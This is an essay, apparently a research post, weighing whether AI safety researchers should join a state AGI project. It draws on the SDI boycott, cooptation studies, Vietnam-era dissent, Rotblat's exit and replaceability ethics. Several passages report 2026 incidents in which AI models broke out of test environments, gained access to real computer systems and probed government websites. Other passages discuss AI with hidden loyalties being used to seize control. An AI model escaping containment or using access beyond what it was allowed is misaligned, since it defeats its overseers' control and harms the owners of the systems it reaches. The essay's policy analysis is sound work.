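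Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, refused to sign a statement against SDI by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, because he had not studied the programme and believed that a scientist should "await the data". His reasoning would also count against signing the pledge. But Congress voted on SDI's budget every year without waiting for the data, and if Gray was right, officials hoped to use each new contract in the meantime as a sign of scientific approval. A scientist who thought it dishonest to use their credentials against SDI without studying it should also have worried about lending those credentials to SDI.

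Other researchers wanted the money for work that had little to do with missiles. J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, used his SDI grant to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. His decision, like that of a researcher who joins a project for the salary, was almost no evidence about the merits of missile defence. But a member of Congress reading a list of contracts would not know why he took the grant. Shealy's purpose is a good answer to the charge that he supported SDI, but his grant could still have made SDI look better supported than it was.

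Many physicists seem to have held views between Shealy's and the boycotters'. The Union of Concerned Scientists hired a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the APS. Respondents saw SDI as a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. So the signers were refusing to do a kind of work that most of their profession thought somebody should do.

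### What the boycott achieved

The boycott did not leave SDI short of researchers. Bridger concludes that large numbers of scientists refused contracts, but thousands of other scientists and engineers took them. After many leading physicists had turned him down, Ionson thought that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, a 1988 special issue of a magazine by anti-war scientists, shows SDI funding for universities rising from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, then falling to $101.3 million in 1987, in constant 1982 dollars. Refusals may have contributed to the fall, but programme managers were also cutting back projects because Congress had given them less than they wanted.

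The organisers also wanted to change minds in Congress, but it is harder to tell whether they did. The table shows SDI's combined budget for the Defense and Energy departments in millions of dollars, taken from Physics Today's *SDI* (1987), and the size of each cut, calculated from those figures.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1985 | 2,001 | 1,621 | 19% |
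| 1986 | 4,010 | 3,109 | 22% |
| 1987 | 5,406 | 3,530 | 35% |

Congress more than doubled SDI's money in two years while giving it a shrinking share of what Reagan asked for. The growing cuts are weak evidence that the boycott succeeded, because they began before it did. Congress had already refused a fifth of the request for fiscal 1985 (first row), which began in October 1984, seven months before anyone at Cornell started collecting signatures. The requests were also growing very fast, so Congress might have made some of the later cuts even if every physicist in the country had supported SDI.

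There were plenty of other reasons to cut SDI's budget. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* reports that staff working for three Democratic senators interviewed more than 75 people involved in SDI and found nothing to justify officials' talk of breakthroughs. In May 1986, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, objected that the program's budget was growing faster than its technology was improving. Voters replaced some of SDI's supporters that November. Money was tight, Soviet leaders were offering deep cuts in nuclear weapons in exchange for limits on SDI, and Reagan's presidency was nearing its end.

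People close to the events disagreed about how much the boycott had mattered. In October 1987 an SDI spokesman insisted that it had "absolutely no impact", according to Steve Nadis, who covered the boycott sympathetically in Science for the People. A congressional aide told Nadis that support for SDI had become very thin, but could not tell how much the boycott had contributed. Some aides called the boycott the biggest thing so far in the campaign against SDI. All of these people, except perhaps the aide who admitted not knowing, had reasons to overstate or understate the boycott's effect.

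The strongest evidence comes from General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI and had no reason to flatter his opponents. In autumn 1985 he claimed that only a few "diehards" still opposed the programme. A year later he admitted that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that many of the signers were people he would very much like to have on his side. It had evidently become harder for him to present scientists as united behind SDI. This supports the premise that respected names have some value to a government project, though it doesn't show that withholding them changed any votes.

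The effect on the public was probably small. In a CBS News and *New York Times* poll, 62% of Americans thought in January 1985 that a Star Wars system could work, and 58% still thought so that November, several months into the boycott. Gronlund later spoke to almost 300 peace activists in Texas and found that fewer than half had heard of the boycott.

No historian appears to have separated the boycott's effect on SDI's budget from these other causes. Bridger treats the refusals as evidence of how scientists' ethical thinking had changed since Vietnam. Rebecca Slayton, in *Discursive Choices*, studies how the boycotters combined scientific and political argument to challenge military funding of academic research. Lakoff and York attribute SDI's vulnerability mainly to its close identification with one president. The boycott's effect on the budget seems hard to isolate because the same legislators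 heard about the pledge, the technical studies and the Soviet offers within a few months of each other. Private records of why wavering members voted as they did might help.

### How an AGI project would differ

The boycotters mostly believed that SDI would not work. In a 1986 poll of members of the National Academy of Sciences in the most relevant fields, 98% said it could not effectively defend American civilians. Sheldon Glashow, a Harvard physicist, thought the idea of a foolproof shield insulted his colleagues' scientific judgement more than their moral sense. On this view, they gave up little by refusing to join, because nobody inside could have made the shield work. Safety researchers who refuse to join a state AGI project may do so because they fear it will succeed. If they are right, careful work inside the project could matter a great deal, and they lose the chance to do it by staying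 out.

David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day, after concluding that nobody could build a trustworthy shield. He also said that if there were a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete, there was nothing he would rather work on. His main reason for leaving would not have applied if the technology had been sound. Andy Ruina, a Cornell engineer (not the Jack Ruina who opposed the boycott), said by contrast that lots of weapons do work, which was "all the more reason not to work on them". An opponent of AGI would have to argue as Ruina did.

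The contrast isn't complete, since many signers also thought SDI was dangerous. Even a leaky shield could provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles. But a budget committee can more easily act on a warning that a project will waste money than on a warning that its success would be dangerous. Legislators who heard that eminent researchers had refused to join an AGI project because it was too powerful might fund it faster, particularly if they thought China was close behind.

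Refusal was also easier for university scientists in 1985 than it would be for many AI researchers. A physicist who turned down an SDI grant kept their job and could apply for money elsewhere. If the government merged the AI companies into a single project, as Aschenbrenner predicted, a safety researcher at one of them might have to resign to refuse the work, like Hohenberg's laboratory scientists.

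SDI also recruited most of its academics to advance the technology, whereas a safety researcher would join an AGI project partly to restrain it. Roy Woodruff came closer to that position than the boycotters did. He managed research on the X-ray laser, one of SDI's most ambitious weapons, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In October 1985 he gave up his post because, he said, two colleagues had made overly optimistic and technically incorrect claims about the laser to the country's leaders, including Reagan. He explained that staying would have lent his "personal technical credibility" to their statements. He still supported the research but wanted the people funding it to get an honest account of it.

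## How joining can weaken opposition outside the project

The scientists who boycotted SDI stayed at their universities, where a reporter or congressional aide could still ask them what was wrong with missile defence. A safety researcher who joins a state AGI project may no longer answer such questions. Most obviously, the opposition loses a critic to the other side. Secrecy rules may also stop the researcher from speaking, the researcher may soften their views to keep their influence, and the remaining critics may start to look extreme. But people who have worked inside an organisation and walked out are often its most damaging critics, so joining can also create new opposition.

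### Recruiting the critics

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that unhappy members of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). He noticed that exit can weaken voice. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

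Researchers who join a state AGI project can weaken the opposition by leaving it. The project would want to hire critics who understand the technology and can explain it to a senator, and the opposition would find those people hardest to replace. How much the opposition loses depends on what the recruit would otherwise have done. It loses very little if the recruit had never spoken to a legislator and never meant to.

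The standard account of why organisations recruit their critics is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a sociological study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor part of the American South. Selznick defined cooptation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. In informal cooptation, the organisation gives a real share of power to a group that could hurt it, usually without admitting that it has done so. In formal cooptation, it gives people visible positions and some of the work but keeps the power.

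Selznick found both at the TVA. The agency gained powerful local defenders by letting the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the established farm organisations, run its farm programme. But the colleges and their allies also pushed the TVA away from some of its conservation policies. Local farmers' associations mostly helped carry out programmes that others had designed.

Cooptation can change the organisation as well as the critic. A safety researcher who joins the project weakens the opposition outside it, but gains some influence over the project in return if they have the authority to stop a training run. They may gain nothing if they only sit on an advisory board that the project is free to ignore.

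### Secrecy

A researcher who moves to a classified project takes on legal duties that a university post does not carry. American officials with access to secrets sign agreements not to disclose them and can face prosecution if they do. Intelligence agencies also require staff to submit writing on related subjects for review, even after they leave.

Researchers who join may also stop speaking publicly about things the law doesn't require them to keep secret. Suppose an interviewer asks a newly cleared researcher whether current AI models could escape their developers' control. Before getting clearance, the researcher would have answered from published evidence. Now they may have read a classified report on the same question, so the safest course is to decline the interview, and the opposition loses an expert on the public evidence.

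Cleared staff can't correct their former allies either. If outside critics accuse the project of something it hasn't done, a researcher who knows the accusation is false may have to stay silent while they repeat it, and an official may then use the error to discredit them. A project could get some of these benefits without hiring anyone, by offering prominent critics a classified briefing.

### The domestication of dissenters

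James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), he asked what had happened to the officials who doubted the war. Some had never taken part in the decisions, because senior generalists shut out the specialists more completely as an issue became more sensitive. Others had stayed and argued, and their colleagues had made a comfortable role for them.

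Thomson called this the "domestication of dissenters". The dissenter wanted to remain part of the group, and the others wanted a clear conscience, so they made the dissenter feel at home. Thomson's own superior called him his "favorite dove", which he admitted gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance. His main example was George Ball, the undersecretary of state, whom colleagues encouraged to act as the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. They periodically asked Ball for his views, but continued to escalate the war. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, while the others felt good because they had given the case against escalation a full hearing.

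Hirschman, who discussed Thomson's article in his book, thought that a dissenter in this position loses power by becoming predictable, because colleagues can discount the objection before they hear it. By accepting the role, the dissenter has also more or less given up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

Thomson's "effectiveness" trap can catch dissenters who have not been domesticated. Officials have influence only while others regard them as effective, and objecting too often uses up that reputation. So they give way on one issue to get a hearing on the next. A safety researcher might accept a weak test in March to keep a say in a deployment decision in June, and by then there may be a bigger decision to wait for. Each concession is sensible, but the researcher can go a whole career without using the influence they were trying to preserve.

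The same reasoning discourages resignation, since an official who leaves gives up any chance, however small, of preventing something bad. Thomson thought the trap was worse in the United States than in parliamentary systems, where a minister who resigns can still speak from the back benches. Hirschman added that members of an organisation that can do great public harm may feel more obliged to stay as it gets worse. Someone who believes AGI could kill everyone would probably still have this reason to stay however badly the project was run.

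Thomson writes that as protest against the Vietnam War grew, the White House assigned its own doubters to calm the protesters, because people who shared a critic's worries were good at answering them. One of his colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days drafting the president's replies to important critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. The doubters were told to keep such people away from busy policy-makers. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. A state AGI project facing worried academics would have the same reason to send its safety researchers to meet them.

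Thomson was drawing on his own experience and had no comparison case. He conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier. The anti-war movement also grew enormously in these years, despite what doubters in the White House told its delegations. His account is therefore good evidence that a government can neutralise dissenters on its staff, but weaker evidence that this holds back the opposition outside. Thomson's own career even suggests that joining can strengthen outside opposition, because after leaving in 1966 he used what he had seen in office to write one of the best-known criticisms of how the war came about.

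### The critics who remain

Suppose a state AGI project has ten well-known critics. Three want to ban AGI, and seven would accept it under strict conditions. If five of the seven join the project, supporters of a ban go from 30% of the outside critics to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind. Officials can then describe the remaining opposition as people no safeguard would satisfy, and cite the five recruits as proof that reasonable critics are content.

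The reaction to Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic went viral in September 2026, suggests why it would matter which critics joined. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, defended Coxon's good faith but regretted that the views reaching the public were some of the most extreme on AI risk. Lambert considered human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and wanted a debate about biological threats and cyberattacks on infrastructure. A legislator who agreed with him would listen more readily to critics with those worries, so the opposition would suffer if those critics joined the project.

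Radical critics can also help moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside funding for moderate civil rights organisations had risen as black militancy grew in the 1960s, apparently because donors came to prefer the moderates to the militants. A safety researcher inside a state project could point to the campaigners demanding a ban and present outside inspections as the milder option. But the researcher would have to be willing to argue for inspections, and may already have fallen into the effectiveness trap of staying quiet to preserve their influence.

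### When an insider leaves

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September, after three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that he worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general knowledge and abilities. Although he was not a safety researcher, he could describe the race from the inside only because he had joined it.

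Earlier departures had attracted far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's reach with the 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike and Sharma both worked on safety, so if expertise determined how far a warning travelled, theirs should have reached more people than Coxon's.

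Timing explains much of the difference. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Polls since February had shown most Americans turning against data centres, partly over electricity prices. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert thought nobody involved had expected the result. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true and false warnings equally easily, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

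Coxon also had support from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, said he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, also backed Coxon's account. Without them, Anthropic's defenders could more easily have dismissed Coxon as one disgruntled employee. Their support suggests that joining doesn't always silence critics.

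Public attention surged after his post and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). It is less clear that many people changed their minds, since a resignation could also activate existing concern. A poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June had already found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

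On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This is not a rise from 27%, because being concerned about a possibility is different from thinking it likely. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, barely changed from March. While 47% wanted companies to slow down, another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that 64% said AI was developing too fast in an October AP-NORC poll.

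Concern had also become more partisan. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A three-year comparison can't show the effect of one resignation. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar split in late September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. If a future insider resigned in protest, half the audience might therefore judge the warning by party.

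The effect on policy is harder to determine. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed safeguards. Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. The companies went further than Congress. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he also promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the commitment.

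But other events that month could have led OpenAI to pause training on 25 September even if Coxon had stayed in his job. Anthropic disclosed another incident the day after Coxon's main announcement made the news, and OpenAI reported that its models had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites. Four days after the pause, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed staff concerns about lax supervision of tests to avoid delaying releases. In November, according to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were major factors in their vote, but the question combined Coxon's subject with a dispute about local building and electricity bills. His resignation is strong evidence that an insider's exit can draw attention to the opposition's case, but only suggestive evidence that it can change policy.

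### Leaving to evaluate from outside

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain his decision sooner than he had intended. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that humanity could permanently lose control to AI within a few years. He said many of his former colleagues felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued.

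Benton joined METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, mainly because he was concerned that a company could lose control of its systems, or enter a period of explosive AI progress, without the public ever knowing. He doubted there would be enough political will to restrain AI while that remained true. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their systems were improving, report accidents and near-misses, and let independent assessors check whether they met minimum safety standards. METR's work could help show that such checks are possible.

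Benton's move suggests that an insider can strengthen outside scrutiny without a dramatic denunciation. He took his experience to an organisation that could use it repeatedly, whereas most public resignations make news only once. Researchers leaving a state AGI project could follow his example only if the project gave a body like METR access. If it refused, they would have far fewer useful places to go.

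### Leaving a secret project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Hitler would get the atomic bomb first. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, so he asked to leave.

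Security officers responded with a file accusing Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, but he refuted much of it. The authorities let him leave on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He left in December 1944, and his departure had no visible effect on the project. Work at the laboratory continued after Germany surrendered the following May, and Rotblat learned about Hiroshima from the radio.

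The agreement kept Rotblat's colleagues from hearing what Groves had said and why Rotblat thought the German threat was over, the two facts most likely to make them reconsider. Even if he had told them, many might have stayed. Rotblat later explained that many scientists stayed out of curiosity or because they thought the bomb would save American lives, and that only a minority were troubled by their consciences. He eventually became a very effective opponent of nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, but that was 51 years after he left, and opponents of an AGI project might have only a few years.

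Scientists who stayed on the project also had trouble being heard. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused detailed, public surrender terms. They sent the petition through official channels because the subject was secret, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing.

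Coxon could tell the public why he was leaving, and Hubinger could confirm the substance while still working at Anthropic. In a classified project, the person leaving may be unable to give evidence, and colleagues may be unable to say whether they agree, while the employer can offer its own explanation. Observers then have little evidence of why the person left, because people also resign over money, health or their families. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that Chris Fall left the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in July 2026 after three months, with no reason given. Classification may have had nothing to do with it, but an unexplained exit like this gives opponents almost nothing they can use.

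Classification also weakens researchers' influence while they are still on the project. Hirschman thought that voice, his term for complaining from within, works best when the people complaining could credibly leave. The managers of an open project might strengthen a safety test to avoid a public resignation like Coxon's, but managers of a classified project have less reason to concede if the researcher can only leave quietly, as Rotblat did. Researchers who join a state project planning to resign publicly if things go wrong are therefore relying on leverage they may lose, unless the terms of the job protect it.

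### Would opposition make the outcome safer?

These losses matter little if the opposition was mistaken. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if all Western AGI development merged into one project, much as Aschenbrenner predicted. Forethought stressed that nobody should be confident either way, but its best guess was that centralisation would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

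With no Western rivals, a single project would control more resources, have less need to sell its best systems to the rest of the world, and work more closely with the government than several companies would. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. A small group might then find it easier to build AI systems with a hidden loyalty to itself and use them to seize permanent control of the country. Safeguards could reduce these dangers, but Forethought had seen no plan that looked nearly strong enough. It also doubted that anything would stop such a project from ignoring its safeguards once the project was powerful.

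People who favour a government project worry first about racing. A company that finds its models becoming uncontrollable can stop, but its competitors may carry on, so its main recourse is to warn the government. Officials running a national project would see the danger for themselves and could slow the work or open negotiations with other countries. They would probably also guard the models better, so they would have less reason to fear that someone who stole the models would overtake them during a pause.

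Forethought agreed that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but thought regulation might achieve much of the same reduction. It expected China to respond to a merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal American models. A project that politicians had promoted to the public as a way to beat China might also be hard to stop at the crucial moment. That objection applies strongly to the USCC's proposal, which made racing the project's stated purpose.

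The events of September 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI paused training without a state project, so companies can sometimes act on danger. But four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing the companies of breaking antitrust law by coordinating their slowdown, the legal risk Benton had warned about. The president also promised that his administration would not hinder the industry's growth, and a government that can stop a dangerous training run may have leaders who don't want to. Nobody can know in advance whether the officials running the project would resemble those who spent decades managing nuclear deterrence cautiously or those who ran the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's staff secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels.

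The disagreement is partly about how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many safety researchers do, and acknowledged that a higher chance could outweigh its worries about concentrated power. A researcher who thinks the chance is 50% and that a state project would halve it has a strong reason to want the project to go ahead, but one who expects the project to speed up a race with China could accept the same 50% and have an equally strong reason to oppose it.

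Forethought also believed that the gap between good and bad versions of a single project mattered more than the choice between one project and several. If so, the most valuable opponents may be those who can improve the project's design. They might demand, for example, that the project only train and safety-test basic models, then share them with private companies that would compete to sell access. Congress would need technically competent outsiders to tell it whether the project was observing such limits, and those are the people the project would most want to hire.

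Opposition can also backfire by making a project more secretive. In 2003, after a public outcry, Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search personal data for signs of terrorism. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that parts of the research had continued under new names at an office within the National Security Agency, where the public could see much less of it.

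A government could not easily hide an entire AGI project, because the data centres and power stations would be enormous. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to a count that Lichtenberg cites. The government could much more easily hide what it was training there and how the safety tests had gone. If opponents persuaded Congress to shut down an open project but not to forbid the work, safety researchers might have to choose between joining a secret project and knowing almost nothing about it.

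## The reply that refusal leaves the work to less cautious people

The main reply to the legitimation argument is that if a critic turns the job down to stay with the opposition, somebody else will take it, and that person will probably worry less about AI.

Defenders of the reply assume that the project will go ahead whoever refuses. A government that wants AGI before China gets it won't give up because one expert declines. Its managers will approach the next candidate, who is likely to be less worried than someone who refused on principle. Suppose 100 people could fill the project's safety posts, and half of them think the project is dangerous. If 40 of those 50 refuse, the managers can still fill every post, but only ten of the remaining 60 candidates, or 17%, share the concern.

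One departure can also cause others. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described an "evaporative cooling" of groups, in which the doubters leave first and the remaining members grow more certain because they hear less dissent. Suppose a project employs five worried researchers. The first will stay only while four colleagues share the worry, the second needs three, the third two, and the fourth one, while the fifth would stay alone. All five stay until the fifth leaves for family reasons. The first then has only three worried colleagues and resigns, which leaves the second with only two, so the second resigns, followed by the third and the fourth.

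The reply is most persuasive about decisions that outsiders never hear of. When a safety test gives an ambiguous result, someone on the staff has to decide whether to report it, repeat the test or explain the result away. A careful employee can influence that decision in a way that a senator can't. Benton's former colleagues at Anthropic felt trapped for this reason.

This reply is least persuasive before the project exists. Congress has not yet funded a state AGI project, so one may not go ahead. A well-known researcher who publicly calls it inevitable, and offers to help on that basis, may make it more likely.

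### Glover, MacAskill and their critics

Someone who refuses a job is replaceable to the extent that another person would do the same work as well or as carefully. Philosophers usually trace the modern debate about replaceability to Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of Glover's examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the research is bad but points out that it will continue with or without him.

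Glover distinguished this excuse from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. To rebut the second claim, he imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. If each bandit steals one bowl of beans, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice the loss any one bandit caused, yet everyone still goes hungry. Glover concluded that people should count imperceptible harms as fractions of the total.

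He took the excuse about replacement more seriously. If somebody else would do the same thing anyway, the direct consequences don't change. Anyone who judges acts by their consequences then has to look at side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for other people. The legitimation argument is largely about such side effects. A researcher could grant that the project's tests would be just as good without them and still object to the effect their name would have in Congress.

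Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each can say he made no difference because the victim would have died anyway, but together they killed him. By this reasoning, if the combined work of 20 researchers made a dangerous project possible, none of them could excuse themselves by pointing to the other 19. The principle is less helpful if hundreds of replacements are waiting, because the project would then have gone ahead even if all 20 had refused.

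William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argued in a 2014 paper, "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference", that many altruists could do more good by taking a lucrative job, even a morally controversial one, and giving away much of their pay than by working for a charity. The charity would otherwise have hired somebody nearly as good. Somebody else would also have taken the controversial job, so most of the harm would have happened anyway, but that person probably wouldn't have given the money away.

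MacAskill's altruist can do good by donating their salary, even if they do the job no better than anyone else would. A safety researcher who joins a state AGI project has to do good through the work itself, by doing it better than their replacement would. If the next candidate is nearly as careful, the researcher adds little, so replaceability can count against joining as well as for it.

One objection to MacAskill's argument comes from labour economics. When someone turns down a job, the employer doesn't always hire exactly one substitute. It may leave the post empty or take a year to fill it, and the substitute leaves a vacancy somewhere else. 80,000 Hours told its readers in 2015 that replaceability mattered less than it had previously suggested. In 2023 it was still unsure how its general advice on harmful jobs applied to AI companies. It thought that speeding up AI was probably harmful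 overall, because society would have less time to prepare, and that it might be wrong to take a seriously harmful job even for a greater good. But it also thought that a careful, leading AI project could help prevent a catastrophe. Bernard Williams raises a separate objection about integrity, using the example of a chemist who is offered weapons work that a keener rival would otherwise do.

### A simple comparison

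A researcher can set what joining gains inside the project against what it costs outside. Let b be the cut in the risk of catastrophe that the researcher would bring, and s the share of that cut that a replacement would bring anyway. Let c be the fall in the chance that the opposition wins binding limits on the project, and d the cut in risk that those limits would bring. Joining is better when

b(1 − s) > c × d

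To see where this comes from, let R be the risk with the post empty and no limits, and let p be the chance that the opposition wins if the researcher stays outside. If the researcher refuses, the replacement takes the post and the risk is R − sb − pd. If the researcher joins, the risk is R − b − (p − c)d. Subtracting the second risk from the first gives b(1 − s) − cd, which is positive when joining makes the world safer.

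Suppose, for illustration, that the researcher would cut the risk by 2 percentage points and a replacement would manage half of that. Suppose also that joining lowers the opposition's chance of winning binding limits by 5 percentage points, and that those limits would cut the risk by 10 points. Joining then removes 2 × 0.5 = 1 point of risk that the replacement would have left and adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points by weakening the opposition, so the researcher should join. If the replacement would manage 90% of the cut, joining removes only 0.2 points and still adds 0.5, so the researcher should refuse. The two effects are equal when the replacement would manage 75% of the cut.

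The table adds three more invented cases, with d at 10 points throughout.

| Researcher's situation | b (points) | s | c | Gain inside | Loss outside | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Replacement half as useful | 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Join |
| Replacement nearly as useful | 2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Skilled but unknown researcher | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Join |
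| Famous adviser without authority | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Replacement who does harm | 2 | −0.5 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.5 | Join |

A careless replacement might be worse than an empty post, for instance by certifying a model that would otherwise have gone uncertified. In that case s is negative, and the reply is strongest. People who make the reply often seem to have this case in mind, whereas their critics imagine a replacement who is only slightly less able.

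A 2-point cut is an enormous effect for one person to have on a danger to everyone. But dividing both b and c by 100 wouldn't change any of the choices in the table, because the gain and the loss would shrink by the same factor. Researchers therefore don't need to know how much they matter to the world, only how their influence inside the project compares with their influence outside it, though that is still very hard to estimate.

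The formula also treats the two kinds of safety as separate, but they may not be. If the limits banned the most dangerous training runs, the researcher's work inside the project would matter less. If the limits required the project to pass difficult tests, they might be useless without competent people to run the tests, in which case the opposition's success would depend on some of its allies having joined the project.

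### Names, labour and authority

The project may be able to replace a famous researcher's labour but not their reputation. Ionson's view of SDI recruits was that two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one. That may hold for some laboratory work, but two obscure researchers can't reassure a senator as well as one famous researcher. A government could train new staff to run safety tests within a few years, but it could not quickly produce another person whom journalists had quoted on AI risk for a decade.

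Replaceability therefore affects c as well as s. If the project could easily hire somebody equally famous, its reputation would rise whether or not this researcher joined. If that person would also have come from the opposition, the critics would lose an ally either way, and the net loss from joining would be small. A researcher has to ask separately who else would do the work and who else would provide the reassurance. The case for joining is strongest for researchers with rare skills and little public reputation, and weakest for well-known researchers with common skills.

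It is hard to tell how good the project's other candidates would be. 80,000 Hours described jobs at leading AI companies as extremely competitive, which suggests that those companies have many able applicants. A classified project would have fewer, because many AI researchers are foreign nationals who couldn't easily get a security clearance, and others would dislike the secrecy. A careful American researcher might be harder to replace there than at a company.

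Whether b is much above zero depends on how much authority the researcher has. 80,000 Hours told readers that they probably wouldn't influence many specific decisions at an AI company unless they were very senior or likely to become so. It thought a good employee could still become part of an organisation's "conscience", and could complain internally, blow the whistle or resign. A state project's secrecy rules would make whistleblowing and resigning much less useful.

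A researcher considering an offer could try to name a decision they would have the power to change. If they can't, their skill and good intentions matter little. The reply also loses force, because a careless person in the same post couldn't do much damage either. The exception is a post with no real power whose holder signs public assurances, because a careless person could do harm by signing one that a careful person would refuse to sign.

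Safety work can also make systems more useful and so speed the project up, which might make b negative. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably helps prevent accidents, but it also lets managers trust the model with more work sooner. The researcher should subtract the harm from this extra speed when estimating b, before comparing it with the loss outside the project.

### Refusing together

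A single refusal may change nothing even if many refusals together would change a great deal. Suppose Congress forbids the project from training its largest model until it employs 20 qualified safety researchers, and only 60 exist. The project can still meet the condition if one researcher refuses, but not if 41 do, because only 19 would remain. Yet each of the 41 could have said truthfully at the start that refusing alone would make no difference.

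Safety researchers could avoid refusing alone by making a conditional pledge, in which each promises to refuse only once 40 others have promised the same. Nobody would then give up the chance to do good inside the project for a refusal that too few others joined. The government could respond by lowering the qualifications for the posts, so the pledge would work only if Congress or the public cared who filled them.

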